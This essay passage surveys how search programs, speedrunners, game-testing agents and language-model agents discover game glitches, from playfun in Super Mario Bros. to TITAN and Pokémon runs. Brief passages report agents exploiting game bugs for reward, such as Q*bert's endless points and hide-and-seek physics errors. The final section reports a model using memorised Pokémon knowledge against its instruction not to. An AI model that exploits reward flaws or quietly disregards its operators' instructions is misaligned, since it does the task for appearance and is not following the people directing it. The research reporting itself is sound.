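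The console has only 2,048 bytes of main memory, and games tend to keep facts such as the score and Mario's position in fixed places. Learnfun assumes that winning means some of these numbers go up. A single number is often not enough, since the level number drops from 4 to 1 when Mario goes from 1-4 to 2-1. So learnfun compares several numbers in order, the way words are alphabetized. A higher world number always counts as progress, and the level number matters only if the world is the same.

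To build such an ordering, learnfun starts with an empty list and adds memory locations one at a time. It picks at random from the locations that would never make the ordering go down during the recording and would make it go up at least once. It stops when no such location remains. Murphy's recording of Super Mario Bros. was about 4,000 frames, or a little over a minute. Learnfun builds many orderings, from the whole recording and from parts of it, and weights each by how much its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises between the start and end of the recording. Negative weights become zero.

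Learnfun also cuts the player's inputs into pieces of 10 frames, a sixth of a second each, which Murphy calls motifs. Playfun strings motifs together at random, with the common ones more likely, to make 40 possible "futures" of 50 to 800 frames. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. For each candidate, play those 10 frames in the emulator, then try out all the futures from the position they lead to.
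3. Choose the candidate whose futures raise the orderings most, and commit to it.
4. Throw away the worst futures and replace them with random ones or altered copies of the best.

Like Go-Explore, playfun relies on saving and reloading the emulator's state. It took about an hour to compute 16 seconds of play. Playfun is a search program rather than a learning agent in the usual sense, since it doesn't train a network or improve at the game between attempts.

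Playfun finished the first level every time. In 1-2, it got stuck on a ledge with four coins, and Murphy spent weeks on the problem. After he corrected a mistake in how learnfun weighted the orderings, Mario collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level. Mario then jumped into the first pit in 1-3, probably because dying there sent him back only a short way and the orderings didn't include his number of lives. In the summary of a later talk, Murphy wrote that the method works on dozens of games, with some "hilariously bad" results.

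### The bugs that playfun met

Murphy describes two bugs in Super Mario Bros. In one, Mario bounces off a Goomba and rises into the feet of another Goomba above him. This should kill him, but he had just passed the top of his jump, and the game counts any contact with a Goomba as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even if the Goomba is above him. The extra bounce carried him onto a platform that he would otherwise have missed.

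Murphy could explain the bug as soon as he saw it, and he doesn't claim it was new. Players had probably triggered it many times, since it needs only two Goombas at different heights and a jump that peaks at the right moment. Anyone who read the disassembled collision code would find the rule behind it. Playfun could choose the jump without the rule, because it tested the jump in the emulator and the orderings kept rising.

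The other bug lets the screen scroll slightly although Mario makes no progress. Murphy remarks that his readers have probably seen it, so players knew of it. When Mario was stuck in the dead end by the coin ledge, the small scrolls and the game's internal counters raised some of the orderings a little, so playfun stayed there jumping against the wall until time ran out.

### Why the programs could not have found code execution

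Playfun couldn't have carried out the 2026 run even if someone had directed its search to the right place. Murphy's emulator accepted input from the first controller only, but the final instructions need both controllers and the run also needs the reset button. Playfun builds its moves from 10-frame pieces of a person's play, sometimes with opposite buttons swapped, while the final instructions change the buttons on every frame. Some of them require combinations that a person almost never presses, such as the first instruction, $CE, which means holding A, B, up, down and left together.

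A program with full control of both controllers would have 65,536 possible inputs per frame, since each controller has eight buttons and so 256 possible states. The chance of hitting a particular 12-frame sequence at random would be about 1 in 10^58. Other sequences would also reach the ending, which improves the odds, but random input would still have no realistic chance.

A learning agent would also have no reward to guide it along the way. The final instructions set up numbers in memory that have no visible effect until the ending starts. In the earlier steps, an agent that earns reward for moving right or finishing levels gains nothing from entering the Minus World a second time, steering a Blooper or filling the enemy slots, and it loses by crashing the game. Playfun simulates at most 800 frames ahead, or about 13 seconds, while the whole route takes more than five minutes.

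Programs in the Mario AI Competition did not play Nintendo's game, and a program that plays the cartridge version can't use the 2026 route either.

The crash in The Lost Levels would have been easier for a program to reach. A casual player triggered it in ordinary play with one controller, so a program that played 8-4 thousands of times would probably trigger it occasionally. But a program like playfun would have detected only that the numbers in memory had stopped going up, and it would have discarded that sequence of inputs and tried another.

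## Celeste, Super Mario 64 and Tetris: programs that search for players

For one step, the team that achieved code execution in Super Mario Bros. had a machine try all 256 possible heights of a Blooper. Players of other games use programs for much larger searches. People who make tool-assisted runs of Super Mario 64 write software that tests variations on a short stretch of play. Researchers used a similar tool in Celeste to see whether random inputs would find a trick that players already knew. In Tetris, a program crashed the game after playing about 200 levels past the point where people usually lost, and players then tried to crash it by hand.

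### The spike jump in Celeste

Maddy Thorson and Noel Berry made Celeste Classic in 2015 for PICO-8, a game engine that imitates an old console by limiting colours, memory and the length of a game's code. They expanded it into Celeste in 2018, and both games have speedrunning communities. The character can jump and can dash in mid-air, and touching the floor restores the dash.

Spikes kill the character, but only if the character is moving towards them. Players use this rule to get across spike pits with a technique called a spike jump:

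1. The player dashes upwards from a lower floor towards the corner of a ledge covered in spikes.
2. The character rises through the spikes from below, which does no harm, and touches the floor underneath them.
3. Touching the floor restores the dash, so the character can jump off the spikes and dash across the pit.

Like the rule that lets Mario stomp on a Goomba above his head, the spike rule depends only on which way the character is moving. Thorson and Berry may have written it on purpose, to spare players who brush against spikes on the way up. In that case the spike jump is an exploit but not a glitch, although Cook and colleagues call it a glitch. Players had certainly seen, repeated and explained it before any program did. Celeste Tech Training, a PICO-8 game from 2023, was made to teach such techniques to speedrunners.

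Cook and his co-authors used that training game to test three ways of building a speedrunning program. They first worked inside the game itself, adding a virtual controller and writing out inputs by hand that successfully performed a spike jump. But a search program also needs to return quickly to an earlier position, and they couldn't add saving and reloading because a PICO-8 game can copy its own memory but can't copy or restore the state of its running code.

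They then moved the search outside the game, using Celia, a tool that a PICO-8 user called gonengazit built for making tool-assisted runs. Their script repeated three steps:

1. Reset the game to the level where players practise the spike jump.
2. Write a file of random inputs and have Celia play it.
3. Score the result with an objective function, a formula that turns each attempt into a number.

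To simplify the search, the script added inputs only on every fifth frame. It performed a spike jump after what Cook and colleagues call a short series of runs. They don't say what the objective function measured, though progress across the pit would be the obvious choice.

PICO-8 has six buttons, so there are 64 possible combinations on any frame. A script that chose freely on each of 60 frames would face about 10^108 possible sequences. Choosing on every fifth frame leaves 12 choices and about 5 × 10^21 sequences. That is still far too many to try, so a short series of random runs must have succeeded because a fairly large share of the sequences work. The researchers had also removed most of the difficulty, since they knew the trick existed, started every attempt in a level that calls for it, and needed only about a second of play. A program that started at the beginning of the game would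 first have to reach such a level, and would have no sign that touching the spikes there could help.

Cook and colleagues write that rediscovering a known glitch is not the same as glitch hunting. If there were another way across the same pit, a search program would keep returning the spike jump because it is the easy solution, so the researchers would have to forbid it. Forbidding it is difficult because a player can do a spike jump with many different timings and with irrelevant button presses mixed in. The researchers suggest either including time in the objective function, so that only attempts faster than the spike jump count, or building situations that nobody knows how to beat.

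To forbid the middle-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check that covered one room and one rope, and they could write it only after they had seen the bug. Rewarding speed avoids the need for such checks, but it would miss any new trick that is slower at first, as many glitches are until players find a use for them.

The third program, written in Python, used Celia to move the game forwards and backwards one frame at a time. This let it try an input, see the result and undo it, and it favoured inputs that led to new situations. The researchers ran it on three other PICO-8 games without changing their code. It generated and replayed random runs in all three, but Cook and colleagues report no glitch from any of them. This set-up was the closest to real glitch hunting, since nobody had told the program what to look for. However, it was only a prototype, which they present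 as a demonstration that the tools work together.

### Counting button presses in Super Mario 64

Cook and colleagues also write that tool-assisted runs "are not guided by AI search" and that people make them by hand. That is broadly right for most games, but it understates how much people use computer search in Super Mario 64.

Much of the glitch hunting in Super Mario 64 is for the A Button Challenge, in which players try to press the A button as few times as possible. The button makes Mario jump, so players have to look for other ways to get him off the ground. According to Ukikipedia's *A Button Challenge*, parts of the challenge appeared on a fan site as early as 2001. The earliest nearly complete count was about 263 presses for all 120 stars. The count was about 212 in August 2013, when the player pannenkoek2012 published his first video about the challenge, and 118 four months later.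 Players have since reduced it to 13 in the original Japanese version.

They keep an exact count of the presses. Some tricks need the button held down but not newly pressed, and those count as half a press, because in a longer run the player can keep holding it from an earlier jump. The 13 remaining presses come from ten situations, some of which occur more than once. Entering the level Tick Tock Clock, for example, takes three presses, so one new way in would save all three. With a list of these situations, glitch hunters know before they start looking where a new trick would help and how many presses it would save.

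Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* reports that Scott, the player behind pannenkoek2012, could spend up to 12 hours working on a single movement by hand, often to save one button press. It also describes Tyler Kehne, a programmer who found the "parallel universes" trick, in which Mario's actual position differs from the position where the game checks for floors. Like the players who disassembled Super Mario Bros., Kehne used his programming skills to understand how the game worked.

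### What the players decide before the search

A program can't try every possible sequence of inputs. A member of TASVideos calculated how many there are in Super Mario 64. The controller has 14 buttons, which gives 16,384 combinations per frame, and the game runs at 30 frames a second, so one second of play has more than 10^126 possible input sequences. A computer that tested a quintillion of them every second would need several times 10^100 years. The real number is much larger because this calculation leaves out the control stick.

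Another estimate on TASVideos is for the simplest case, an NES game with one button, at about 10,000 processor instructions per frame. If a modern computer could run ten billion of those instructions a second, with no time lost to emulation, it would get through a million frames a second. In a year, by saving and reloading, it could try every input sequence up to about 43 frames long, or 0.7 seconds.

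Players therefore narrow the search first. For the script in TASVideos' *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, the user chooses a short section of play, a clear goal, the buttons to press and a range of frames for each press. The script then tries every timing within those ranges. If a player knows that a trick takes one press of A, starting within a 20-frame window and lasting 1 to 20 frames, there are 400 possibilities to try. If A could be held or not held on each of 40 frames, there would be about a trillion. The script's creator says this "isn't really brute-forcing", since the user has already ruled out almost everything.

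FramePerfection's *Super Mario 64 bruteforcers* describes a more flexible project. The project uses a version of the game's source code that fans reconstructed from the cartridge, so its programs can run part of the game directly, without an emulator. Each program, called a module, deals with one problem and is meant to improve an existing tool-assisted run. A module works on candidates, each of which consists of a sequence of inputs, the play it produces, a score, and anything else the user wants to record, such as Mario's horizontal speed or the angle he faces. The module repeatedly alters the inputs, simulates the result and updates the scores.

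The person who writes a module has to settle several things before it can run:

- which part of the game to simulate, and from what exact starting position
- how the program may alter the inputs
- which numbers to record for each candidate
- how to turn those numbers into a score

Each choice requires knowledge of the game. If a trick depends on reaching a certain speed at a certain angle, someone has to know that before they can design a score that rewards it. FramePerfection describes the project as an early work in progress and does not guarantee that it works. *Wafel*, another program for making Super Mario 64 runs, has an interface for players who want to write their own brute-force searches.

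A third program, Scattershot, beat the time of expert authors of tool-assisted speedruns (TASers) in one level of Super Mario 64. A player reported in a TASVideos forum thread that it had that day "absolutely rolled TASers in Whomp's Fortress". Alyosha, who writes emulators and is an experienced TASer, was surprised to learn that a bot could optimise the game at all. It is unclear from the posts whether Scattershot used a new glitch or performed known movements better. The same question applies to FramePerfection's modules, since a program built to improve an existing run will mostly find better versions of what the run already does.

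### Comparison with Go-Explore

Like Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge, these programs start from exact positions, try different inputs and produce a list of inputs that works from one starting point.

Players' search programs cover much less of the game than Go-Explore does. Go-Explore searches outward from the start of the game, while a Super Mario 64 module starts in the middle of a person's run and searches only around that point. Go-Explore's tiny grayscale images of the screen are detailed enough to tell the rooms of a temple apart. In Super Mario 64, two attempts can look identical on screen but differ slightly in speed or angle, which may decide whether a trick works. Go-Explore would treat them as the same state. Players avoid this by recording speed and angle directly, much as one version of Go-Explore uses Joe's position.

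One proposal on TASVideos would have come closer to Go-Explore's archive. Players had a video of what they called an upwarp, in which Mario suddenly moves from a lower platform to a higher one, and they wanted to find the inputs that caused it. The proposal was to reduce each frame of the video to a black-and-white outline and have an emulator search for inputs that produce the same outline. The program would store all the matching inputs for each frame, then continue from each of them to the next frame. The proposer also considered a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the best attempts. It would score attempts by how closely they matched the video, with an enormous bonus for any that triggered the upwarp.

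The video would guide the search more closely than Go-Explore's archive does, because it gives a target for every frame. But many different inputs produce almost the same picture, so the stored set could grow very quickly. The plan also assumes that the inputs caused the upwarp. If a fault in that one console caused it, no sequence of inputs would reproduce it. The video alone was not enough for people to repeat or explain the upwarp.

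People still had to perform the tricks found through this work, and sometimes they did so before anyone had made a tool-assisted version. In 2024, a player called Marbler finished Super Mario 64 without pressing A. Set Side B's *PannenKoek on Reducing Whomp’s Fortress’ Tower to 0 A Presses* says the run took place over five days. Most versions of the game still require one press, to get past a pole in the level Bowser in the Fire Sea. Only the version for the Wii Virtual Console, Nintendo's emulator for the Wii, avoids it. Gizmodo Australia quotes Marbler as saying that nobody had yet made a tool-assisted version of such a run. The game's tool-assisted community requires runs to play back on a console, and Marbler said that the Wii version's many problems make this practically impossible for all but very short runs.

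### StackRabbit plays Tetris until it crashes

Nintendo published its version of Tetris for the NES in 1989. The pieces fall faster as the level rises, and from level 29 they drop one row every frame instead of every second frame (janus, 2025, *Submission #10117*). A piece then crosses the 20 rows of the playing area in a third of a second. For a long time, level 29 was effectively the end of the game because players could not move the pieces sideways quickly enough.

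In 2021, the programmer Greg Cannon released a video of StackRabbit, a program he wrote to play this version. The program reacted to the pieces as they appeared, so bad luck could still hurt it, but Cannon had removed all human limits on its reaction time and input technique (Nintendo Life, 2022). It reached level 237 and scored 102,252,920 points in about 65 minutes before the game crashed, according to Gizmodo. The best human scores at the time were a little over 1.6 million. StackRabbit cleared 3,112 lines, according to TechEBlog's *AI Artificial Intelligence NES Tetris Game StackRabbit*.

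Press reports called StackRabbit an AI, but did not explain how much of its play came from training and how much from search. The two are easy to confuse in Tetris. On a board ten columns wide, a piece has at most 34 ways to land. The game also shows the next piece, so a program can search every pair of landings, at most 1,156, well before the first piece touches down. To choose between the results, the program needs a way to judge which stack of blocks is safest. A programmer can write that judgement by hand or have the program learn it from many games. Without knowing which Cannon did, it would be wrong to count StackRabbit as a learning agent that discovered a glitch. Any player that survived long enough could have run into the crash, whether or not it had learned to play.

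StackRabbit played a modified version of Tetris (Fortune, 2024). At least the scoring must have been different, since the original displays six digits and StackRabbit's score has nine. A person playing the original cartridge would therefore not necessarily encounter the crash at level 237.

### Colours that nobody had planned

Before the crash, StackRabbit also showed the colour glitches that begin at level 138, which human players had not reached. Tetris normally cycles through ten sets of colours, using one set per level. biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash* traces the glitches to a calculation that subtracts 10 from the level number and treats the result as a signed byte, which can only hold values from −128 to 127. At level 138 the result should be 128, but the program reads it as −128, so it looks for the colours in the wrong part of memory and uses whatever numbers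 it finds there. Gizmodo linked the game's visual glitches to the growing load on the processor, but biggieblog's account is more convincing because it explains why the colours fail at exactly that level.

The wrong colours are the same every time because the numbers in memory don't change. Players call each set by its name in Cannon's video. Two of the sets caused trouble when people reached those levels, though anyone who had watched the video knew which levels they were. "Dusk" is dark blues and greens, and "Charcoal" is black, grey and white, so some pieces nearly vanish against the black background.

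### Which line clears crash the game

Some other arcade and console games always break down at a particular level, but a Tetris player can avoid the crash for a while. MetaFilter's *After 34 Years, Someone Finally Beat Tetris* gives two of the conditions that cause it. The earliest possible crash comes at the end of level 154, if the player completes the level by clearing a single line. At level 157, clearing any single line crashes the game. A player who clears two or more lines at once can get past the first of these crashes, and one who reached level 256 would find it identical to level 0, according to biggieblog.

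Fortune credits StackRabbit with helping to map where the crash might occur, while biggieblog credits a player called HydrantDude with the explanation. Somebody had to study the code or test it at many levels to find conditions this exact, because watching one game crash at level 237 on modified software could not have revealed them.

Whether the game crashes depends on the level, the number of lines cleared and whether the clear ends the level, all of which affect how much work the program does before the next frame begins. The most likely explanation is that a routine, probably the one that adds up the points, sometimes doesn't finish in time. This would also explain why StackRabbit got so far past the first possible crash, since a game that counts points differently would take a different amount of time to do so.

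A person first crashed the game using software, in a tool-assisted run that m_riss (2022) published in July 2022 as *Submission #7624*. The crash came after 70 minutes. This run also used an altered game, with a seventh digit added to the score and cheat codes that lifted another limit past level 29. The submission lists 22,531 re-recordings, about one for every 11 frames of the finished run, so making it was also a search, done by a person one step at a time.

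A tool-assisted player can also influence which pieces come next, which StackRabbit could not do. The notes to a follow-up run on TASVideos describe pausing the game to delay the moment when a piece lands, which changes the pieces that come next and makes the valuable long bars more likely. In December 2025, janus brought the time down to 34 minutes and 6 seconds, on a game file listed as the standard American release.

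Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old from Oklahoma who plays as Blue Scuti, was the first person to crash NES Tetris in live play. In December 2023 he missed the chance to crash it at the end of level 154, played on, and crashed it at level 157. Players then competed to reach the earliest possible crash. fractal161 did so on 3 January 2024, and PixelAndy soon after. biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* places both crashes at level 155, which begins as the last line of level 154 disappears.

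Nobody had encountered the crash in ordinary play before StackRabbit did, since it needs at least level 155 and in 2021 the best players were only just getting past level 29. Someone may have triggered it earlier by using cheat codes to start at a very high level, which has been possible with the right device since the early 1990s.

### Who did which part

The three examples divide the work differently:

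| | Celeste spike jump | Super Mario 64 | Tetris crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the target** | Researchers, who took a trick that players teach | Players, working on one section of a run | Nobody at first, then players |
| **Searching** | A program using random inputs | Players by hand, and programs that vary a player's inputs | StackRabbit, by playing on |
| **Explaining** | Players, before the experiment | Players, often from the code | Players, from the code |
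| **Performing** | Players and the program | Software replaying a run, and sometimes players live | StackRabbit, tool-assisted runs, then Gibson |

The searches in Celeste and Super Mario 64 were feasible because people had first narrowed them to a second or a few seconds of play, in a place where they had reason to expect a result. These players had learned where to look from years of earlier glitches, most of which they had found by trial and error. Even a choice of target that looks like insight therefore comes partly from earlier searching.

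StackRabbit had no such guidance and didn't need any, because Cannon wanted it to play as well as possible, and a program that kept playing for a higher score would eventually reach the crash. The same search would not have found an upwarp in Super Mario 64, because ordinary good play doesn't lead to one.

Players could plan for the Tetris crash once it had been explained. After StackRabbit's game, they knew that Tetris could break somewhere beyond level 200, which no person could hope to reach. They then learned that clearing a single line at the end of level 154 would be enough, so they could aim for a point about 80 levels earlier and plan that clear in advance.

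## Game testing: agents built to find bugs

People retell the stories of Q\*bert and box surfing because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often agents find bugs. Researchers who build agents to test games count the bugs the agents find, and some compare the agents with professional testers. They build these agents for a practical reason. In *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) point out that testers struggle to cover the huge maps of modern games. The maps also keep changing during development, so testers may have to repeat a check hundreds of times.

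### Walk Monster: a search with no learning

In 2012 the programmer Casey Muratori wrote a tool called Walk Monster for The Witness, a puzzle game in which the player walks around an island. He wanted a complete map of where the player could go, and thought that many developers release games without knowing this.

The tool uses a function that takes two points and tries to move in a straight line from one to the other, using the game's own collision code. Muratori could have had a program look for gaps in the map instead, but that would have missed errors in the movement code. From each point it reaches, Walk Monster does the following:

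1. It checks for recorded points nearby in each of eight directions.
2. Where it finds none, it walks a fixed distance that way and records a new point wherever it ends up, even if it hit something.
3. Where it finds one, it walks there to make sure the way is open. If something blocks it, it records the place where it stopped.

An earlier version chose random targets across the whole island and barely entered some rooms. The regular pattern fills each room before long.

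After a few days' work, the tool had revealed several faults. At the side of one platform, the player could walk on slopes that should have been too steep. Elsewhere, an invisible obstacle blocked the way because someone had deleted a rock but not its collision shape. The player could also pass through a group of rocks that should have been solid, but only from left to right.

Walk Monster had no reward and didn't improve with practice. It could be this thorough because the player in The Witness can't jump, so their position on the ground describes nearly everything that matters. It also had no rule for what counts as a fault, so Muratori spotted the faults himself in the map it drew. The released game used new movement code that he designed to be provably robust (Muratori, 2018, *Killing the Walk Monster*).

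### Rewarding an agent for new places

Jumping and climbing make a search like this much harder, because where a player can go then depends on speed and timing as well as position. A learning agent can pick up these skills, but if it is rewarded for winning, it will ignore most of the map.

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore rewarded agents only for going to places that other agents had rarely visited. The researchers, who work at the game company Electronic Arts (EA), built a test map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, lifts and series of jumps. Their program keeps a list of visited points at least five metres apart and counts the visits to each. An agent near a point that has had N visits receives

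reward = 0.5 × (1 − N/500).

The first visit to a point earns a reward of about 0.5, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing, so agents have to keep finding new places. The program trained 320 agents at once with shared visit counts. Each attempt lasted one minute and began at a known point, usually one with few visits. The agents covered about 90 per cent of the map in 24 hours. Agents that moved randomly from starting points chosen the same way reached only the easy areas.

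Lu and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford, had more success with random moves. They used the exploration phase of Go-Explore, the method that returns to saved positions in Montezuma's Revenge, and covered a city map 1.5 kilometres square in 10 hours on one machine. A learned curiosity reward with the same saved positions did better at first, but random moves covered more in the end.

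The two results probably differ because Lu and colleagues returned their agents to a saved position every 128 steps, compared with every 3,000 steps in the EA study. With frequent returns, random agents don't need to complete the long chains of exact moves that they fail at in Montezuma's Revenge. The maps were also different, so the studies don't show which method is better in general.

In both studies, the agents received no reward for finding a bug. Covering more of the map only makes an agent more likely to run into one, and some studies measure coverage alone. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which two cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game's levels than one, but that result doesn't show how many bugs they would find.

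### How a program recognises a bug

An agent that falls through the floor has no way of telling that this shouldn't happen. Testing software therefore needs a rule for deciding whether something is a fault, which software engineers call an oracle. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists the usual categories, and other studies show how programs check for some of them:

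- **Crash.** The game stops working. This is the easiest fault to detect, and the program saves the actions that led to it.
- **Stuck player.** The agent can't go on. Gordillo and colleagues counted how many attempts ended at each point, since a point where unusually many end is probably a trap.
- **Invalid state.** The game gets into a condition that its rules don't allow.
- **Poor balance.** The game is much too easy or too hard.
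- **Graphics and sound.** Something looks or sounds wrong, which is hard to check without a person.

Testers need a separate rule to detect when an agent reaches a place that should be unreachable. In the EA study, designers draw a boundary on the map and the program saves the route of any agent that crosses it. Lu and colleagues used the navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces that a game's computer-controlled characters use to find their way. They flagged any position more than three metres from the mesh as unexpected. Conversely, a part of the mesh that no agent can reach may be blocked by mistake.

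A navigation mesh is useful for checking agents but bad for steering them, because an agent that follows it can miss bugs. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first presented by EA at a conference in August 2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues left the collision shape off one wall so that players could walk through it. A scripted agent that followed the mesh went round the wall every time. A learning agent that earned reward for getting closer to its goals soon learned to walk through it.

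### Planted bugs and real ones

Bergdahl and colleagues also planted five spots where a player would get stuck, and they found all five by looking at where agents ran out of time. They compared the agents with a human player only on score, not on finding bugs. They estimate that their computers played as fast as 3,000 people, but this counts each choice three times because the game repeats it for three steps. Training took between 50 million and a billion frames for each small test area.

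In the later EA study, Gordillo and colleagues' agents found all the sticking points the researchers had planted and at least three faults they hadn't. Agents fell into a gap between two platforms and couldn't get out. They climbed a wall at a corner where the slope was wrong, which let them skip the lift. They also got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky, much as OpenAI's hiders may have used errors in contact calculations to get rid of ramps. The map's makers hadn't known about these faults, but they were the researchers themselves, and they had no human testers for comparison.

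Lu and colleagues' agents consistently found both bugs planted on a small map. On the larger maps they also reached many places far from the navigation mesh, but the researchers did not count how many of these were real faults. They also did not use human testers.

Planting bugs in a game lets researchers calculate what share of them an agent finds, but planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones because someone had to think of them first. In a survey reported in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), one respondent objected to a study of this kind: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about".

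Wuji, a testing program described by Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), found bugs that nobody had planted. Zheng and colleagues first studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to write four rules for detecting crashes, stuck players, poor balance and invalid states. Wuji combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm and scores its agents on both winning and reaching new situations. Both matter because agents have to be able to win to reach the later parts of a game, but agents trained only to win skip everything off the direct route.

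The researchers tested Wuji on a simple maze game and two commercial games. In the commercial games it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. That is few compared with the 1,349 bugs that Zheng and colleagues had collected, though they don't show how many were left to find. The paper's abstract mentions no comparison with human testers.

### Six exploits in NHL 26

A learning agent tends to find one good trick and repeat it, but a tester wants a list of bugs. Cook and colleagues foresaw this problem in Celeste, where a search program would keep returning the spike jump. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) addresses it in a development version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26.

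The agent controls a forward who tries to score against a goalie controlled by the game. The agent can act only once every five frames, and the program smooths its stick movements, so that a person could copy whatever it finds. When the researchers trained 20 agents separately, nine learned the same snapshot from the left, and the other eleven learned the same backhand from the right.

The researchers then trained agents one after another. After each agent finished training, the program recorded its usual type of shot and its average position over 100 goals. Later agents earned nothing for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one PC. Nineteen of them produced a method that scored at least 10 per cent of the time, but only three of those were among the last 11 rounds.

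When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the agents' methods matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. These exploits still worked because the agents were playing an outdated version of the game. The study reports no exploit new to the developers. It also doesn't give the total number the testers had found, so the share the agents missed is unknown.

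The program can't distinguish an exploit from a good shot, so a person has to review the list. The agents also surprised the researchers by scoring without shooting, and the program at first failed to record these goals because it checked only for shots. Different runs find different methods, so an exploit's absence from a second run after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. A tester still has to check by copying the agent's movements by hand.

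### Testers built on language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, tested a program called TITAN on two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN describes the state of the game in short text, such as "high" or "low" health, and suggests about five sensible actions. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o chooses what to do. After 20 actions without progress, TITAN prompts the model to work out what has gone wrong, what to try next and whether the problem is likely to be a bug. TITAN also checks for crashes and for actions that take far longer than usual. About 30 per cent of its reports are false alarms.

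Wang and colleagues' study of TITAN has the most direct comparison with people. The researchers chose 20 tasks and used bugs already reported to the developers, without telling TITAN or the human testers where the bugs were. TITAN detected 82 per cent of them, a new version of Wuji 45.5 per cent, and three professional testers about 18 per cent. The paper gives the number of bugs as nine in one place and apparently fifteen in another, but the percentages fit nine, five and two out of eleven.

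The human testers completed every task, while TITAN completed 95 per cent. But the testers saw only 27 per cent of the possible situations in one game and 41 per cent in the other, while TITAN saw more than 70 per cent in both. The testers seem to have taken the direct route through the tasks and missed situations off that route. They were also new to both games, so people who had tested the games for months might have done much better.

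TITAN also found four previously unknown bugs. Its list of sensible actions helps it finish tasks but probably makes it less likely to find glitches that depend on strange inputs, such as pausing rapidly in Super Mario Land 2.

Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, measured how well language models find bugs in 30 small games that other AI agents had built. The model predicts what each action should do, compares this with what happens, and tries to repeat anything odd before reporting it. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of the 124 listed bugs (48.39 per cent). No human testers took part in the search. The list came from an automated tester's reports, and three professionals checked it beforehand. The games may contain other bugs that no agent had noticed, so a model's true share could be lower.

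### Why testers and speedrunners want different bugs

Testers look mainly for errors that spoil the game for players. Cook and colleagues note that a glitch can be harmless in this sense and still help a speedrunner. For example, the rule that lets Mario stomp on a Goomba above his head hardly harms anyone's game, so a tester may never report it, but it can give a speedrunner an extra bounce. Testers treat places where players get stuck as urgent, while a speedrunner only has to avoid them.

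The detection rules reflect what testers want to find. They would probably catch the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge, because the player can't leave the room, and the endless bonus in Q\*bert, because the round never ends. They might miss box surfing, because a surfing seeker doesn't crash the game, get stuck or leave the play area. A check for unreachable places could catch prop flying in Half-Life 2, but only if the agents could pick up objects and had learned to fly.

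Testers and speedrunners also do different things with the same bug. When a test program detects a crash, it saves the actions that caused it so that a programmer can fix the bug. Simplistic6502 instead looked for a way to control the crash he saw in The Lost Levels. Cook and colleagues describe getting from noticing a glitch to finding a use for it as a challenge for AI research, which a program that stops at the crash doesn't attempt.

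### Unknown to whom?

A bug can be new to a game's developers even if players have known about it for years. Lu and colleagues write that games increasingly come out with many bugs, which players discover and developers then take months to fix. Test teams miss these bugs, and a developer's bug list contains only what somebody has reported.

One of the two games Wang and colleagues used had been running for more than five years and had hundreds of thousands of players a day, and the other had been running for ten years. Some players may have met the four new bugs and restarted the game without reporting them. Players of online games also have a reason to keep a profitable bug secret, because the developers will remove it once they hear of it.

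A bug may also be too recent for players to have found. Wang and colleagues write that popular games often receive hundreds of code changes a day, so a tester can be the first to find a bug that is only hours old. NHL 26's testers found their exploits while the game was still in development. Fuchs and colleagues don't reveal which of their agents' methods count as exploits, to avoid helping players use them.

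## Language models: agents that have read about the glitches

Some of the newest game testers run on language models. When one of them uses a glitch, it may be recalling something from its training text, which can include walkthroughs, speedrunning wikis, forum threads and the source code of games. The earlier agents did not raise this problem. The network that exploited the endless-points bug in Q\*bert, for example, started from random parameters, so it learned everything it did in the game by playing.

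This knowledge can be very specific. In Pokémon Red, thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City until the player buys a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. Human players have to discover this by exploring. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameBoyWorlds* that OpenAI's GPT-5 can describe this solution without playing the game.

Much of the evidence about recall comes from Pokémon, a series in which the player walks from town to town, trains creatures to fight, and wins eight badges by beating gym leaders. Several developers have set up language models to play the early games, often on a livestream.

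### Writing about events before they happen

Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. The company did not publish the program that connected the model to the game. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes building such a program and running it in July 2026. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Its instructions were not to rely on its memorised knowledge of Pokémon games. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

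qingze then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, when the model had just chosen Bulbasaur as its first creature, it wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and challenge it. That could have been a guess, since only two creatures were left. But the model also wrote down which city to visit next, whom to talk to there and what to collect. The item was Oak's Parcel, which the game didn't hand over for another 141 turns. Nothing on the screen could have supplied that information, so the model must have recalled it, despite the instruction.

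*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its model of that name, describes a similar experience in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project by an independent developer, Joel Zhang. In the first run, the model spent many hours trying to find an item called TEA for the thirsty guards. The guards want tea in FireRed, but Gemini was playing Pokémon Blue, where the item doesn't exist. For the second run, the prompt told the model to act as a player completely new to the game. Google says this helped it avoid several such mistakes, but may also have kept it from using useful knowledge.

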